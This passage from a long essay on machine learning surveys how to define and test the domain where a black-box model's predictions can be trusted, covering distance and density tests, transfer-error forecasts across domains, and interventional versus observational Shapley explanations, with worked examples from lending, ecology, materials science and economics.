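A density estimate supplies only the denominator of this ratio. In their example, the training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and the unfamiliar inputs a normal distribution with mean 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect density model treats inputs as more suspicious the further they are from 0 in either direction, and has an AUC of about 0.86. Ignoring the density and treating larger inputs as more suspicious raises the AUC to about 0.92, because the unfamiliar inputs tend to be larger. This second rule would do very badly if the unfamiliar inputs had a mean of −2 instead. The best test therefore depends on where the unfamiliar inputs come from,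 which the lender usually does not know.

This argument convincingly explains what the detectors measure, but it matters less to someone who only wants to restrict a black box. That person needs to know whether f(x) is likely to be right, and x's origin matters only as evidence of this. Rejecting a photograph that shows several objects may be sensible even though it comes from the training distribution. Li and colleagues also count it as a failure when a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another did not flag more than 95% of the examples from a different dataset for the same task. If the model judged those examples correctly, a user would want it to accept them.

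The dogs are a problem on either view, because a network with no label for dogs cannot classify them correctly. Li and colleagues want users to decide whether they need a model to flag shifted inputs or to handle them, since the two aims can conflict. When they trained a network to give low-confidence predictions on a large set of outlying images, its accuracy on shifted versions of familiar images fell by more than 10%.

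### Domains in chemistry, ecology and materials science

Toxicologists use models that predict from a compound's structure whether it will be harmful. Principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) call for such models to have a defined domain of applicability. Dunn and Beltran (2026), in *Beyond survivorship bias*, consider analysis of this domain essential for judging whether the available evidence supports a safety prediction.

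A chemist can meet the requirement in many ways. The library that Adamczyk and Staniszewski describe has eleven domain tests and more than 30 methods for turning a molecule into a list of numbers. The choice of method affects which molecules count as similar, and they add that nobody can know in advance which method will suit a given task. Combining the tests and methods could in principle define several hundred different domains for the same model.

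Ecologists face this problem when they turn measurements from scattered sites into a map. In 2021, Hanna Meyer and Edzer Pebesma proposed that such maps should show their area of applicability. For each place on the map, they compute a dissimilarity index from predictors such as rainfall or temperature. The index is essentially the distance to the nearest training example divided by the average distance between training examples, with predictors weighted by their importance to the model.

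The modeller sets the threshold using cross-validation, which splits the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others. The threshold is the largest distance from any held-out example to its nearest neighbour in the other parts, leaving out extreme values. The aim is to accept only inputs that resemble the training data at least as closely as the cases on which the modeller measured the model's error.

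In the data with the gap, if the modeller leaves out one example at a time, the nearest remaining example is always 1 away. The threshold is then 1, and 5.5 is outside the domain. If the modeller instead leaves out the whole group 1–3 and then the whole group 8–10, the distances run from 5 to 7. With a threshold of 7, everything from −6 to 17 is inside. But the measured error will probably be much higher, because it now comes from predicting one group with a model trained only on the other. The method lets the modeller claim the lower error only for the smaller domain.

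Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving Beyond Spatial and Random Cross-Validation in Environmental Modelling*, tested this on simulated maps of forest biomass in part of the Amazon basin, where they knew the true error everywhere. The cross-validation error matched the true error better inside the area of applicability than across the whole map. They also note that the method can fail when the model lacks an important predictor, because a distant region can resemble the training data on the predictors the model has, even though those predictors relate to biomass differently there.

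In materials science, Schultz and colleagues use the model's prediction errors to set the cut-off. They note that a model's domain has no unique definition, and count a group of materials as inside if the model predicts it better than a naive model that always gives the average. This means RMSE/σ_y < 1, where RMSE is the root-mean-square error and σ_y is the standard deviation of the outcomes. They repeatedly hold out whole clusters of materials, so that some test cases are unlike the training data, and compute the score d and the error for each case. They then choose the cut-off on d that best separates the groups inside the domain from those outside.

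The separation was perfect for 16 of 20 combinations of dataset and model. Schultz and colleagues warn that this partly reflects overfitting, since they chose the cut-off using the same groups. The results for single materials were weaker. With a random forest that predicted a property of superconductors, the chosen cut-off accepted essentially every material, so it did not filter out inaccurate predictions. About 62% of the accepted materials had errors below the limit, the same share as among all the materials.

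The University of Wisconsin-Madison group that developed the method also uses it. *Machine Learning Materials Properties with Accurate Predictions, Uncertainty Estimates, Domain Guidance* (2024) applies it to models of 33 properties, labeling each new prediction by whether the material is in the domain. In *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening*, Meng, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) used it to search for materials with an unusually high or low work function, the energy needed to pull an electron out of a surface. They wanted very reliable predictions, so they set the cut-off at d = 0.97, where RMSE/σ_y was about 0.5. About 10.5 million of 11 million candidate surfaces passed.

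After further screening, the researchers checked roughly 1,500 surfaces with slower physical calculations. About 80% of the model's predictions agreed with these within the stated uncertainties, and the search produced 436 surfaces with extreme values. But the test labelled every surface in the original data with a work function above 7 electronvolts as outside the domain. A search restricted in this way may miss the most extreme of the materials it is meant to find.

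### Resembling the data and being predicted accurately

Tests based on ranges, distances or density measure how much an input resembles the training data, but the user wants to know whether the expected loss at that input, E[L(y, f(x)) | x], is small enough. Choosing a cut-off from observed errors uses resemblance to predict loss. This follows Friedman's advice to find a theory's scope from its errors, but the score still ranks inputs by resemblance rather than expected loss.

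Schultz and colleagues compute their score from the training inputs alone, so it is the same for every model trained on them, but the cut-off depends on the model. For data on the strength of steel, the cut-off was 0.88 for neural networks, 0.85 for a random forest, 0.78 for linear regression and 0.43 for support vector regression. An alloy with a score of 0.6 is therefore inside the domain of the first three models but outside that of support vector regression.

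The cut-off also depends on how much error the user will accept. On an artificial dataset, Schultz and colleagues first allowed a random forest's errors to be as large as the average deviation of the outcomes from their mean. The best cut-off was 1.00, and 93% of the accepted cases were within the error limit. When they allowed only a quarter of that error, the cut-off fell to 0.74 and 97% were within the limit. When they allowed a hundredth, the cut-off fell to 0.27, but only 19% were within the limit. Even the cases most like the training data often had larger errors than that, so accurate predictions could no longer be identified by their resemblance to the training data.

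Models can also be accurate on inputs that do not resemble their training data. *Can machines learn density functionals?* (Akashi, Sogal and Burke, 2025) reviews models that predict the energies of molecules. One was trained on arrangements of the atoms in malonaldehyde, a small molecule in which a proton can move. The training data contained no arrangements close to the moment of transfer, but the model still described the transfer accurately, if less so than other arrangements. Another model was trained on simulated force fields that could each hold one electron. It never worked on fields that could hold two, even though a small change can turn a field that holds one electron into a field that holds two.

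Akashi and colleagues suggest that the first kind of success occurs when the model has found a representation in which the new cases lie between old ones. If so, a better measure of resemblance might have predicted both results. But to find that measure, a user would need to know which features of a molecule matter to the model or to the physics, and users of a black box typically don't know this.

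Two inputs can also be equally far from the training data for different reasons. Dunn and Beltran describe two such compounds. Chemists may never have explored the region around one, but may have repeatedly abandoned the region around the other after seeing signs of danger. The abandoned compounds left few or no safety results, so a distance test treats both gaps alike. This worries Dunn and Beltran because generative AI now proposes compounds from the abandoned regions. A lender has a similar gap in its data if its loan officers used to refuse certain applicants for good reasons they did not record. Those applicants never received a loan, so the files contain no defaults by them.

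Setting the cut-off by error is also circular, as *Opportunities and Challenges for Machine Learning in Materials Science* (2020) points out. The modeller has to know the errors to draw a domain around the inputs where they are acceptable, but error estimates are reliable only inside the domain. Holding out whole clusters, as Schultz and colleagues do, provides real errors on inputs unlike any the model has seen. The resulting cut-off is sound for new inputs that are unfamiliar in the same ways as the held-out clusters. If the lender sets its cut-off by holding out one region of the country at a time, the cut-off may work for applicants from a new region, but there is little reason to expect it to work for applicants with a new kind of job.

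## How to evaluate a model inside its domain and across domains

Suppose a lender sets aside 10,000 past applicants before training, and its model then turns out to be wrong about 6% of them. The true error rate on such applicants could be somewhat higher or lower. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits the difference for any model and any training distribution. For n independent test cases,

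P(|measured rate − true rate| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²).

With n = 10,000, the right-hand side equals 0.05 when ε is about 0.0136. The lender can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is within about 1.4 percentage points of the measured rate, or between 4.6% and 7.4%. To halve that margin, it would need four times as many test cases.

As in any held-out test, the lender must finish the model before testing it, and the test cases must come from the distribution on which the model will be used. If a lender compares 100 finished models on the same applicants and wants the margin to hold for all of them at once, it has to widen the margin to about 2.0 points.

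### Errors that an average hides

The overall error rate is an average of the error rates for each group, weighted by group size. If a model is wrong for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of applicants, that group adds only 0.02 × 0.60 = 0.012, or 1.2 percentage points, to the overall rate. If the model is wrong for 5% of the other applicants, the overall rate is 6.1%, the same as for a model that is wrong for 6.1% of every group.

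A lender that suspects a problem with this group can check it directly. About 200 of the 10,000 test applicants belong to it, and Hoeffding's margin for 200 cases is 9.6 points, easily small enough to distinguish 60% from 5%. But the lender has to think of the group first. If it records 20 yes-or-no facts about each applicant, there are more than a million possible combinations, and most of them have no test cases.

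An error rate also doesn't tell the lender whether a better model is possible. Some borrowers with identical files repay and others default, so even the best model will make mistakes. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which Drew Fudenberg and colleagues proposed for economic models:

completeness = (baseline error − model's error) / (baseline error − best achievable error).

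The baseline is a naive rule, such as predicting that people value a gamble at its average payout. If the baseline error is 20, the model's error 12 and the best achievable error 10, the model's completeness is 0.8, because it removes 8 of the 10 points of error that could be removed. When the data contain many outcomes for each distinct input, a table of the best prediction for each input approximates the best achievable error. Otherwise, economists can use a flexible black box as a rough substitute for the table. Several studies that do this find that economic models of choices between gambles are nearly complete. A lender with a nearly complete model would gain little from refining the formula and would do better to collect new information about applicants. However, a completeness score applies only to the distribution on which it was measured.

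### Treating the domain as the unit

A held-out test on applicants from one country does not measure how well the lender's model would do in another. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2022) address this problem in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* by sampling domains instead of individual cases. A domain might be a village, a country or the group of people who took part in an experiment. An analyst collects data from many domains, trains a model on one, tests it on another and repeats this for every ordered pair. The errors form a table with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. The diagonal is empty, so 44 domains give 44 × 43 = 1,892 errors.

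Andrews and colleagues measure each result in three ways:

- Transfer error is the model's average loss on the test domain.
- Normalised transfer error is the transfer error divided by the lowest error that any of the methods under comparison achieves when fitted to the test domain itself.
- Transfer deterioration is the transfer error divided by the error of the same method when fitted to the test domain.

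Suppose a model's predictions miss by $12 in a new domain. The same method would miss by $8 if fitted to that domain's data, and the best method would miss by $6. The normalised transfer error is then 12/6 = 2, and the transfer deterioration is 12/8 = 1.5. Normalising matters because some domains are harder to predict than others, whatever the method. A deterioration close to 1 shows only that refitting the method to local data would bring little improvement, so a method that is equally bad everywhere will also score close to 1.

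### A forecast for a domain nobody has seen

The analyst can use the table to forecast the error in a 45th domain by assuming that the domains are exchangeable, meaning that any of the 45 was equally likely to be the one missing from the data. This holds, for example, if all 45 are random draws from the same population of domains.

Someone who could see all 45 domains would have a table with 45 × 44 = 1,980 errors. The error that the analyst wants to forecast is equally likely to be any of these. The analyst sees only 1,892 of them, and takes their 95th percentile as an upper limit. At least 95% of the 1,892 visible errors are at or below that limit, which is about 90.8% of the full 1,980. This is true whichever domain is missing, so the new error has at least a 90.8% chance of being at or below the limit. In general, with n domains, r of them used for training, and τ as the percentile written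 as a fraction, the guarantee is

τ(n − r)/(n + 1).

The same argument applies to a lower limit at the 5th percentile. The new error has at most a 9.2% chance of falling outside at each end, so it lies between the two limits with a probability of at least

2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 ≈ 0.816.

Andrews and colleagues therefore call these 81% forecast intervals. Wu (2026) proves the tighter bound (2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + 1) in *Computational Methods in Economics*, a dissertation that contains a later version of the joint paper. This bound raises the confidence level for the same intervals from 81% to 0.90 × 43/45 = 86%.

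The guarantee improves with the number of domains, regardless of how many cases each contains. If a lender with data from five regions used the whole range from the lowest observed error to the highest, Wu's bound would guarantee only 4/6, or 67%. The lender would need 39 regions to reach 95%.

The forecast also applies to a procedure that first picks a training domain at random. A lender whose model was trained on one particular region should look only at that region's row of the table. If the lender has tested the model in 43 other regions, and the next region is exchangeable with them, the chance that its error in the next region exceeds all 43 earlier errors is at most 1 in 44.

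### Predicting what a gamble is worth to people

Andrews and colleagues applied their method to experiments in which people state the certain payment they would value as much as a gamble. The data came from 44 groups of participants, or subject pools, in 14 papers, one of which covered 30 countries and contributed 30 of the pools. Each pool contained between 72 and 8,906 answers. Each gamble had two possible prizes, and the models predicted the answers from the prizes and their probabilities.

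Two of the methods were economic theories. Expected utility theory assumes that people weight the value of each prize by its probability. The version in the experiment had one adjustable parameter, for how quickly extra money loses its value. Cumulative prospect theory also lets people treat gains and losses differently and misjudge probabilities. It replaces the probability p of the larger prize with a weight

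w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ).

For example, with δ = 0.8 and γ = 0.6, people treat a 10% chance as if it were about 18%. The full version has four parameters. The black boxes were a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts from the answers to similar gambles.

Within a single pool, the black boxes predicted slightly better than the theories. Both black boxes had lower held-out errors than both theories in 38 of the 44 pools. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility theory's error was 1.21 times the random forest's. A researcher with only these results would probably have chosen a black box.

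Across pools, the order was different. These are the intervals from the 5th to the 95th percentile, as Wu reports them:

| Method | Transfer error ($) | Normalised transfer error | Transfer deterioration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility theory | 2.6–16.4 | 1.04–2.14 | 1.00–1.30 |
| Prospect theory (four parameters) | 2.5–16.0 | 1.02–2.62 | 1.00–1.82 |
| Random forest | 2.7–31.4 | 1.02–6.42 | 1.02–6.42 |
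| Kernel regression | 2.8–33.6 | 1.02–5.33 | 1.01–5.29 |

The lower limits are almost the same, so every method sometimes transferred well. The upper limits differ greatly. The black boxes could be five or six times less accurate than the best method fitted to the new pool, while the theories stayed below three times. Each interval mostly reflects how much pools vary, so the overlap between them is not evidence against a difference. A direct comparison on the same pairs of pools is more informative. The random forest had a lower error than prospect theory in about 35% of pairs, but rarely by much. In the worst case, its error was more than 32 times as large.

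Wu reports that the results were similar when each paper counted as one domain. With three training pools instead of one, the forest's interval narrowed considerably, but its limits stayed higher than prospect theory's.

### Why the black boxes did worse

The black boxes may have transferred badly because they learned quirks of the people in one pool. Andrews and colleagues tested this with the 30-country study, in which nearly all the pools answered questions about the same gambles. If quirks were the problem, the black boxes should have transferred badly between countries too. Instead, the intervals for transfer error were indistinguishable across methods, and the gaps on the other two measures shrank.

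Wu then divided the same study into 24 domains, one for each of 24 gambles, each containing the answers from every country. A model trained on one gamble now had to predict the value of another. This time the theories did much better than the black boxes, by an even larger margin than in the original comparison.

For example, suppose a gamble pays $10 with a probability of 50% and nothing otherwise, and people value it at $3. An economist assumes that the utility of z dollars is zᵃ and solves 3ᵃ = 0.5 × 10ᵃ, which gives a ≈ 0.58. A decision tree trained on the same answer predicts $3 for every gamble. If another group values the same gamble at $4, both models miss by $1. But suppose a new gamble pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, and people value it at $11. The utility formula gives about $10.90, while the tree still gives $3, which is less than the $10 minimum payout.

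The change in inputs was thus the main source of the difference. Wu confirms this by predicting the ratio of the random forest's error to prospect theory's from facts about the gambles, without using any of the answers. Always guessing the average ratio gave a mean squared error of 2.57. Using facts about both the training and test gambles reduced it to 0.76, and using facts about the training gambles alone reduced it to 0.98. The most useful predictor was whether the larger prize varied in the training pool. When the forest trained on one of the three pools where it did not, its error averaged 5.47 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.43 times for the other pools.

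A simple range test would have flagged the worst of these cases. If every training gamble had the same prizes, any gamble with a different prize is outside the range. A researcher who restricted the forest to gambles within that range would have avoided its largest errors but had no predictions for the other gambles, for which the theories could still give usable predictions.

### What the result implies about assumptions

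The models with economic content did better on new gambles, but their assumptions are not especially realistic, so the experiment doesn't clearly support Friedman's critics. Expected utility theory ignores the ways people misjudge probabilities, which is one reason economists developed prospect theory. Prospect theory, the more realistic of the two, predicted better within pools. Across pools, the upper limit for normalised transfer error was 2.14 for expected utility theory and 2.62 for prospect theory, so on this measure the extra realism did not help.

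The two theories have a fixed formula that connects the value of one gamble to the value of any other. The formula also keeps every prediction between the two prizes, which is a modest and mostly true assumption about people. A random forest has no such rule. The experiment does not separate the effect of this assumption from the effect of the rest of the formula, but a test of a forest whose predictions had to stay between the prizes could. Wu leaves such combinations of theory and black-box models to future work.

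The theories' advantage does not seem to come from simplicity. Wu cites evidence that prospect theory can fit a very wide range of answers to gambles with two prizes, even though it has only four parameters. The black boxes were general-purpose methods with default settings, trained on a single pool, so their results are weak evidence about a black box that starts with more knowledge.

In *Teaching Economics to the Machines*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a model of that kind to price options, which give the holder the right to buy or sell an asset at a fixed price. They first trained a neural network on artificial data from an economic model, then trained it further on real prices. The resulting network substantially outperformed both the economic model and networks trained only on real data. The gains were especially large when data were scarce, when markets were unstable, and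 when the economic model was not too far wrong. Friedman could point out that an economic model with false assumptions improved the predictions, though his critics could answer that the size of the improvement depended on how false the model was.

### Foundation models of human choice

Some recent black-box models were trained on data from far more than one subject pool. Centaur, for example, is a large language model fine-tuned on accounts of psychological experiments. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) reports that the data cover 160 experiments on topics such as memory, learning and decision-making. Pirolli (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, adds that they contain over 10 million trials from about 60,000 people, and that Centaur outperformed every specialised model in the comparison.

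Pirolli nevertheless thinks that Centaur leads away from a theory of the mind, towards "a unified model of behavior sans cognition". Wong similarly complains that accurate predictions do not answer the question "Why?". *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) disputes that models like Centaur are general across domains at all.

That dispute is partly about transfer error. Good predictions for new trials from the same 160 experiments show that Centaur works inside a very broad domain. To learn how such a model would do on a 161st experiment, researchers could train it on 80 of the experiments and measure its error on each of the other 80. If the new experiment were exchangeable with those 80, the chance that the model's error on it would exceed all 80 measured errors would be at most 1 in 81. However, psychologists often design new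 experiments to differ from old ones, so exchangeability may not hold.

In *Tabular Foundation Models and the Unity of Economic Behaviour*, Aguiar (2026) tested whether a Google model trained only on artificial tables could predict a person's choices in one domain from that person's choices in the other domains. The data came from 1,000 American adults who each completed up to 26 lists of choices. In each list, one option becomes steadily more attractive from row to row, and the person picks the row at which to switch to it. Aguiar grouped the lists into eight domains, including known risks, losses, payments at different dates and sharing money with others.

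The model's average error, measured in rows, was 17% lower than the error from always predicting the median choice. The gain disappeared when Aguiar shuffled the visible choices among participants, so it came from consistent differences between people. The model also did better than two methods trained from scratch on the same information.

Next, Aguiar replaced the last stage of the model, which turns its internal values into predictions, with a single utility rule for all eight domains. The rule placed about 66% of choices within two rows of the right one, compared with 71% for the original model and 40% for the median. When Aguiar fitted the rule without any outcomes from the domain it was predicting, the rule placed about 63% within two rows and kept 78% of the original model's improvement over the median.

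This is an easier test than the one Andrews and colleagues set. The model's weights stayed fixed, but it saw 100 other participants' answers to the list it was predicting, whereas the random forest saw no answers from the new pool. All the participants also belonged to one survey. Aguiar's results are good evidence that a black box can use information about a person from one kind of decision to predict another, but they don't show how well it would predict a kind of decision for which nobody has answers. Aguiar also cautions that keeping a model's parameters fixed does not make it reliable after a change of policy, because the meaning of the internal values it computes may change.

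### Choosing the domains

In the 30-country study, the black-box models and the theories predicted about equally well when each country was a domain, but the theories predicted much better when each gamble was a domain. The appropriate division depends on what a researcher wants to predict. Dividing by country tests predictions of how people in another country will value familiar gambles, while dividing by gamble tests predictions of how people will value a new gamble.

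A lender that tests a model by splitting its loan files by region can estimate the model's performance only in new regions. It can't use the results to estimate performance next year unless years differ from one another much as regions do.

Exchangeability may also fail within the chosen class. Andrews and colleagues give the example of an energy-saving programme. Hunt Allcott found that its first sites had characteristics that made it work unusually well or badly there, so a forecast from those sites could be wrong about later ones. An analyst who knows how much more likely each kind of domain is among future cases than in the data can weight the errors accordingly.

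Usually nobody knows this exactly. The analyst can instead assume that no kind of domain is more than Γ times as likely, or less than 1/Γ times as likely, among future cases as in the data. One then takes the worst limits that any weights in this range would produce, which makes the interval wider. Even so, the guarantee in Wu's version falls to

(2τ − 1)(n − r)/(n + Γ²).

For the 44 pools, one training pool and the 95th percentile, this is 81% when Γ is 2, 56% when Γ is 5 and 27% when Γ is 10. No value of Γ is large enough if the new domain is of a kind that could never have appeared in the data.

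The comparison between methods is more robust than the forecasts. For every value of Γ, the worst-case upper limit for prospect theory was no higher than the random forest's at every percentile from the median up.

New policies are a difficult case because they can change the relation between inputs and outcomes (the Lucas critique). Andrews and colleagues suggest treating the periods before and after each past policy change as a pair of domains. An economist with records of many similar changes could measure how well models fitted to data from before a change predicted outcomes after it. A policy without precedents would have no such pairs to test on.

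### Matching the test to the place of use

Sometimes the modeller knows exactly where the model will make predictions, but not the outcomes there. Ecologists who make maps, for example, have measurements from a limited number of sites but know the rainfall, temperature and other predictors everywhere on the map. They still disagree about how to estimate the map's error.

Random cross-validation holds out sites at random. If the sites are clustered, each held-out site has a close neighbour in the training data, so the test is easier than predicting for distant parts of the map. Spatial cross-validation holds out whole blocks of land, which can make the test harder than the real task. Linnenbrink and colleagues cite a map of forest biomass in central Africa whose R², the share of variation that the predictions account for, ranged from 0.14 to 0.53 depending on the evaluation method. For a global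 map of soil nematodes, R² was 0.46 with random cross-validation and 0.19 with spatial cross-validation.

One proposal, called prediction-domain adaptive evaluation, is to match the test to the predictions needed for the map. The modeller measures how far each place on the map is from its nearest training site, then divides the sites so that held-out sites are about as far from the remaining ones. Suppose the sites are typically 1 kilometre apart, but the average place on the map is 20 kilometres from its nearest site. Random cross-validation would test predictions over about 1 kilometre, large blocks might test them over 50, and an adaptive split would aim for about 20.

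Linnenbrink and colleagues compared the methods on their simulated maps of Amazon biomass, for which they knew the true error. They placed the training sites in four ways: at random across the whole area, with some parts left out, in clusters, and entirely outside the region that the model had to map. They repeated each simulation 100 times. Random cross-validation worked well for random sites but tended to underestimate the error for the other arrangements. Spatial cross-validation greatly overestimated the error for random sites. The adaptive method gave reliable estimates for the first three arrangements.

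Lenders could use the same idea, because they see new applications long before they know who will default. A lender could measure how much the new applications differ from its past ones, then choose test cases that differ by a similar amount. Like any check on inputs alone, this would miss a change in how often similar applicants default.

In the fourth arrangement, where the model had to map a new region, even the adaptive and spatial methods underestimated the error. All the sites were in one region, so no split could produce held-out sites that differed from the rest as much as the new region did. Linnenbrink and colleagues point out that only a random sample of measurements from the mapped area gives an unbiased estimate. A lender that has only lent to salaried people could do the equivalent by making some loans to the self-employed and waiting to see who repays.

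## Explanations that hold only on the training domain

A lender can measure its model's accuracy only on applicants whose outcomes it knows, but it can run the model on any applicant details, including combinations no real person could have. Many post-hoc explanation methods rely on this by altering an applicant's details and recording how the prediction changes. Some of the altered applicants may be far outside the model's domain, so the explanation may describe how the model behaves on impossible applicants instead of real ones.

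An explanation meant to match the model only on realistic inputs avoids this problem and largely avoids Rudin's objection to imperfect imitations, but it cannot answer every question a user might have.

### Explaining a model by altering its inputs

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, measures how much a model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the cases. LIME explains a model's prediction for one case by fitting a linear model to the original model's predictions on variations of that case. The linear model's weights are the explanation. Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Applied to a model, they divide the difference between its prediction for one case and its average prediction among the features.

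All three methods can produce inputs unlike any real case. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses gender and pregnancy. Shuffling the pregnancy values among the cases makes the model predict outcomes for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women.

A tiny example shows what can go wrong. Suppose that two features, x₁ and x₂, are always equal. Both are 0 in half of the cases and 1 in the other half, the outcome y equals x₁, and the model is

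f = x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)².

On every real case the second term is zero, so the model outputs x₁ and makes no errors. Shuffling x₂ makes the features unequal in about half of the cases. The output is then wrong by 10, a squared error of 100, so the mean squared error rises from 0 to about 50. By this measure x₂ is very important. Yet the simpler model f = x₁ gives the same output for every real case, and shuffling x₂ does not affect it.

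A LIME-style linear fit can also mislead. For the real case (1, 1), the closest variations are (0, 1) and (1, 0), where the model outputs 10 and 11. The linear fit to these three points is 20 − 9x₁ − 10x₂. In this fit, raising either feature lowers the output, but in the real data the output rises from 0 to 1 when both features do.

This model is contrived, but flexible models can behave just as oddly where they have no data. Hooker and Mentch simulated 2,000 cases with ten features, five of which had equal effects on the outcome. When they made two of the five strongly correlated, permutation importance ranked that pair above the other three for random forests and neural networks, but kept the correct ranking for linear models. Because the true relation was linear, the linear models were right even about feature combinations absent from the training data, while the forests and networks had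 to extrapolate.

A linear model can also fail badly if it includes interactions between features. In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) fitted such a model to a standard dataset of Boston house prices. The model predicted 6.0 for one house (the average house value was about 22.5), but the Shapley value of the tax feature for that house was 448. The calculation included altered versions of the house, and the model predicted −1,000 for one of them. Such errors affected a random forest's explanations much less.

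### Making only realistic alterations

In the two-feature example, shuffling x₂ only among cases with the same x₁ changes nothing, because those cases also have the same x₂. The importance of x₂ therefore falls from 50 to 0. Shuffling x₁ only among cases with the same x₂ also changes nothing, so both features look irrelevant, although either one is enough to predict the outcome perfectly. Shuffling them as a pair raises the mean squared error to 0.5, because the pair carries information even though neither feature adds any to the other.

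Restricted shuffling therefore measures what a feature adds to the rest. If a model predicts perfectly and x₁ enters it only as a separate term with a coefficient of 1, restricted shuffling raises the mean squared error by the average of

2 Var(x₁ | the other features).

Borgonovo and colleagues repeated Hooker and Mentch's simulation and found that this quantity was 0.167 when x₁ was independent of the other features and 0.033 when its correlation with one of them was 0.9. A user who concludes from a low score that the model ignores the feature will often be wrong.

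With continuous features, there may be no two cases that match on every feature except the one being altered, so the analyst has to model which combinations are realistic. Borgonovo and colleagues propose predicting each feature from the others and shuffling only the prediction errors. They first convert every feature to a bell-shaped scale, which keeps the altered values within the observed range. In the housing data, this cut the importance of a zoning feature from about 220 to 0.72. Another of their methods, which generates artificial copies of the features, cut it only to 54. They designed both methods to produce realistic houses, so the large gap suggests that the result depends heavily on how the analyst models realism. Choosing a test for whether a case belongs to a model's domain involves the same difficulty.

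Images need an even more elaborate model. Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2020), in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*, argue that altered inputs should be ones the training distribution could have produced, because the predictive model has learned only from such inputs. For a photograph of two impalas, they used a generative network to replace one animal at a time with a generated patch. The classifier gave "impala" a probability of 0.904 for the original photograph, 0.898 without the animal on the left and 0.307 without the one on the right. LIME had picked out only the animal on the left. This is strong evidence against LIME's explanation of this photograph, provided that the generated patches resemble the classifier's training data.

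### True to the model or true to the data

The calculation of Shapley values starts from the average prediction and reveals the features of a case one at a time. Each feature gets credit for how much it changes the prediction, averaged over all possible orders. The model also needs values for the features still hidden. The interventional version takes these from all cases, while the observational version takes them only from cases that match the revealed features.

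Another model, f = x₁ + 10x₂(1 − x₁), outputs x₁ on all real data, and its average prediction there is 0.5. For the real case (1, 1), if x₂ is revealed first, the interventional version averages f(0, 1) = 10 and f(1, 1) = 1 to get 5.5, so x₂ gets 5.5 − 0.5 = 5. Revealing x₁ then lowers the prediction to 1, so x₁ gets −4.5. In the opposite order, x₁ gets 0.5 and x₂ gets 0. Averaging over the two orders gives −2 for x₁ and 2.5 for x₂. In the observational version, revealing either feature determines the other, so whichever comes first gets 0.5, and each gets 0.25 on average.

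The same calculation for four models gives these values for x₁ and x₂:

| Model | Interventional | Observational |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₂ | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x₁ + 10x₂(1 − x₁) | −2 and 2.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

The observational values are the same for all four models because they depend only on the outputs for real cases. The interventional values distinguish x₁ from x₂, but they also depend on outputs for inputs that no real case has. They also do not always show which features a model uses. The model x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² uses x₂, but revealing x₂ changes the output by 5 in one order and −5 in the other, so the effects average to zero.

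*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the dispute over the observational and interventional versions of Shapley values. Janzing and colleagues, and Sundararajan and Najmi, prefer the interventional version because the observational one can credit a feature that the model never uses. Frye and colleagues object that the interventional version tests the model on impossible inputs. Kumar and colleagues see the existence of two versions as a serious problem for using Shapley values to explain models at all.

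Chen and colleagues think the choice depends on the explanation's purpose. They recommend the interventional version for someone who wants to know why a bank's model turned them down, because that explanation should be true to the model. To test this, they trained a model on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by each version of the Shapley value, and set the top features to their average values one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further with the interventional ranking.

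"True to the Model or True to the Data?" recommends observational Shapley values for scientific discovery because they are true to the data. Its experiment used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to use a few genes from each correlated group and leave out the others. The observational ranking spread credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes.

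The loan test was bound to favour the interventional version. In a linear model, the interventional value of feature i is βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ), where βᵢ is the feature's coefficient and μᵢ its average. This is how much the model's score changes when the feature is set to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change one feature and keep the rest fixed, which may produce a combination the lender has never seen. In the two-feature example, changing x₂ alone from 1 to 0 raises the output of x₁ + 10(x₁ − x₂)² from 1 to 11. An explanation that covers only real cases would not show the applicant this increase.

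Auditors may want either version. Chen and colleagues trained a mortality model without body mass index, and the observational version still gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features such as waist circumference. A regulator could use this to detect a model that relies on substitutes for a forbidden feature, but the same result would mislead a regulator who wanted to know whether the model uses the forbidden feature itself.

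*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds a version of Shapley values that accounts for which features cause which. If x₁ causes x₂, setting x₁ to 1 also sets x₂ to 1, but setting x₂ leaves x₁ unchanged. This suits an applicant who wants to know what would happen if they changed something. However, the user has to know the causal relations, and setting x₂ can still produce a combination unlike the training data.

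Researchers still disagree about which of the two main versions to use. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) treats both as useful, while *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice controversial. Borgonovo, Rudin and colleagues want importance measures that avoid unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues seem right that the two versions answer different questions. For a model used only within its domain, the observational version can show how outputs relate to the features of real cases, but not which of two matching features the model uses.

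### Models that agree on every real case

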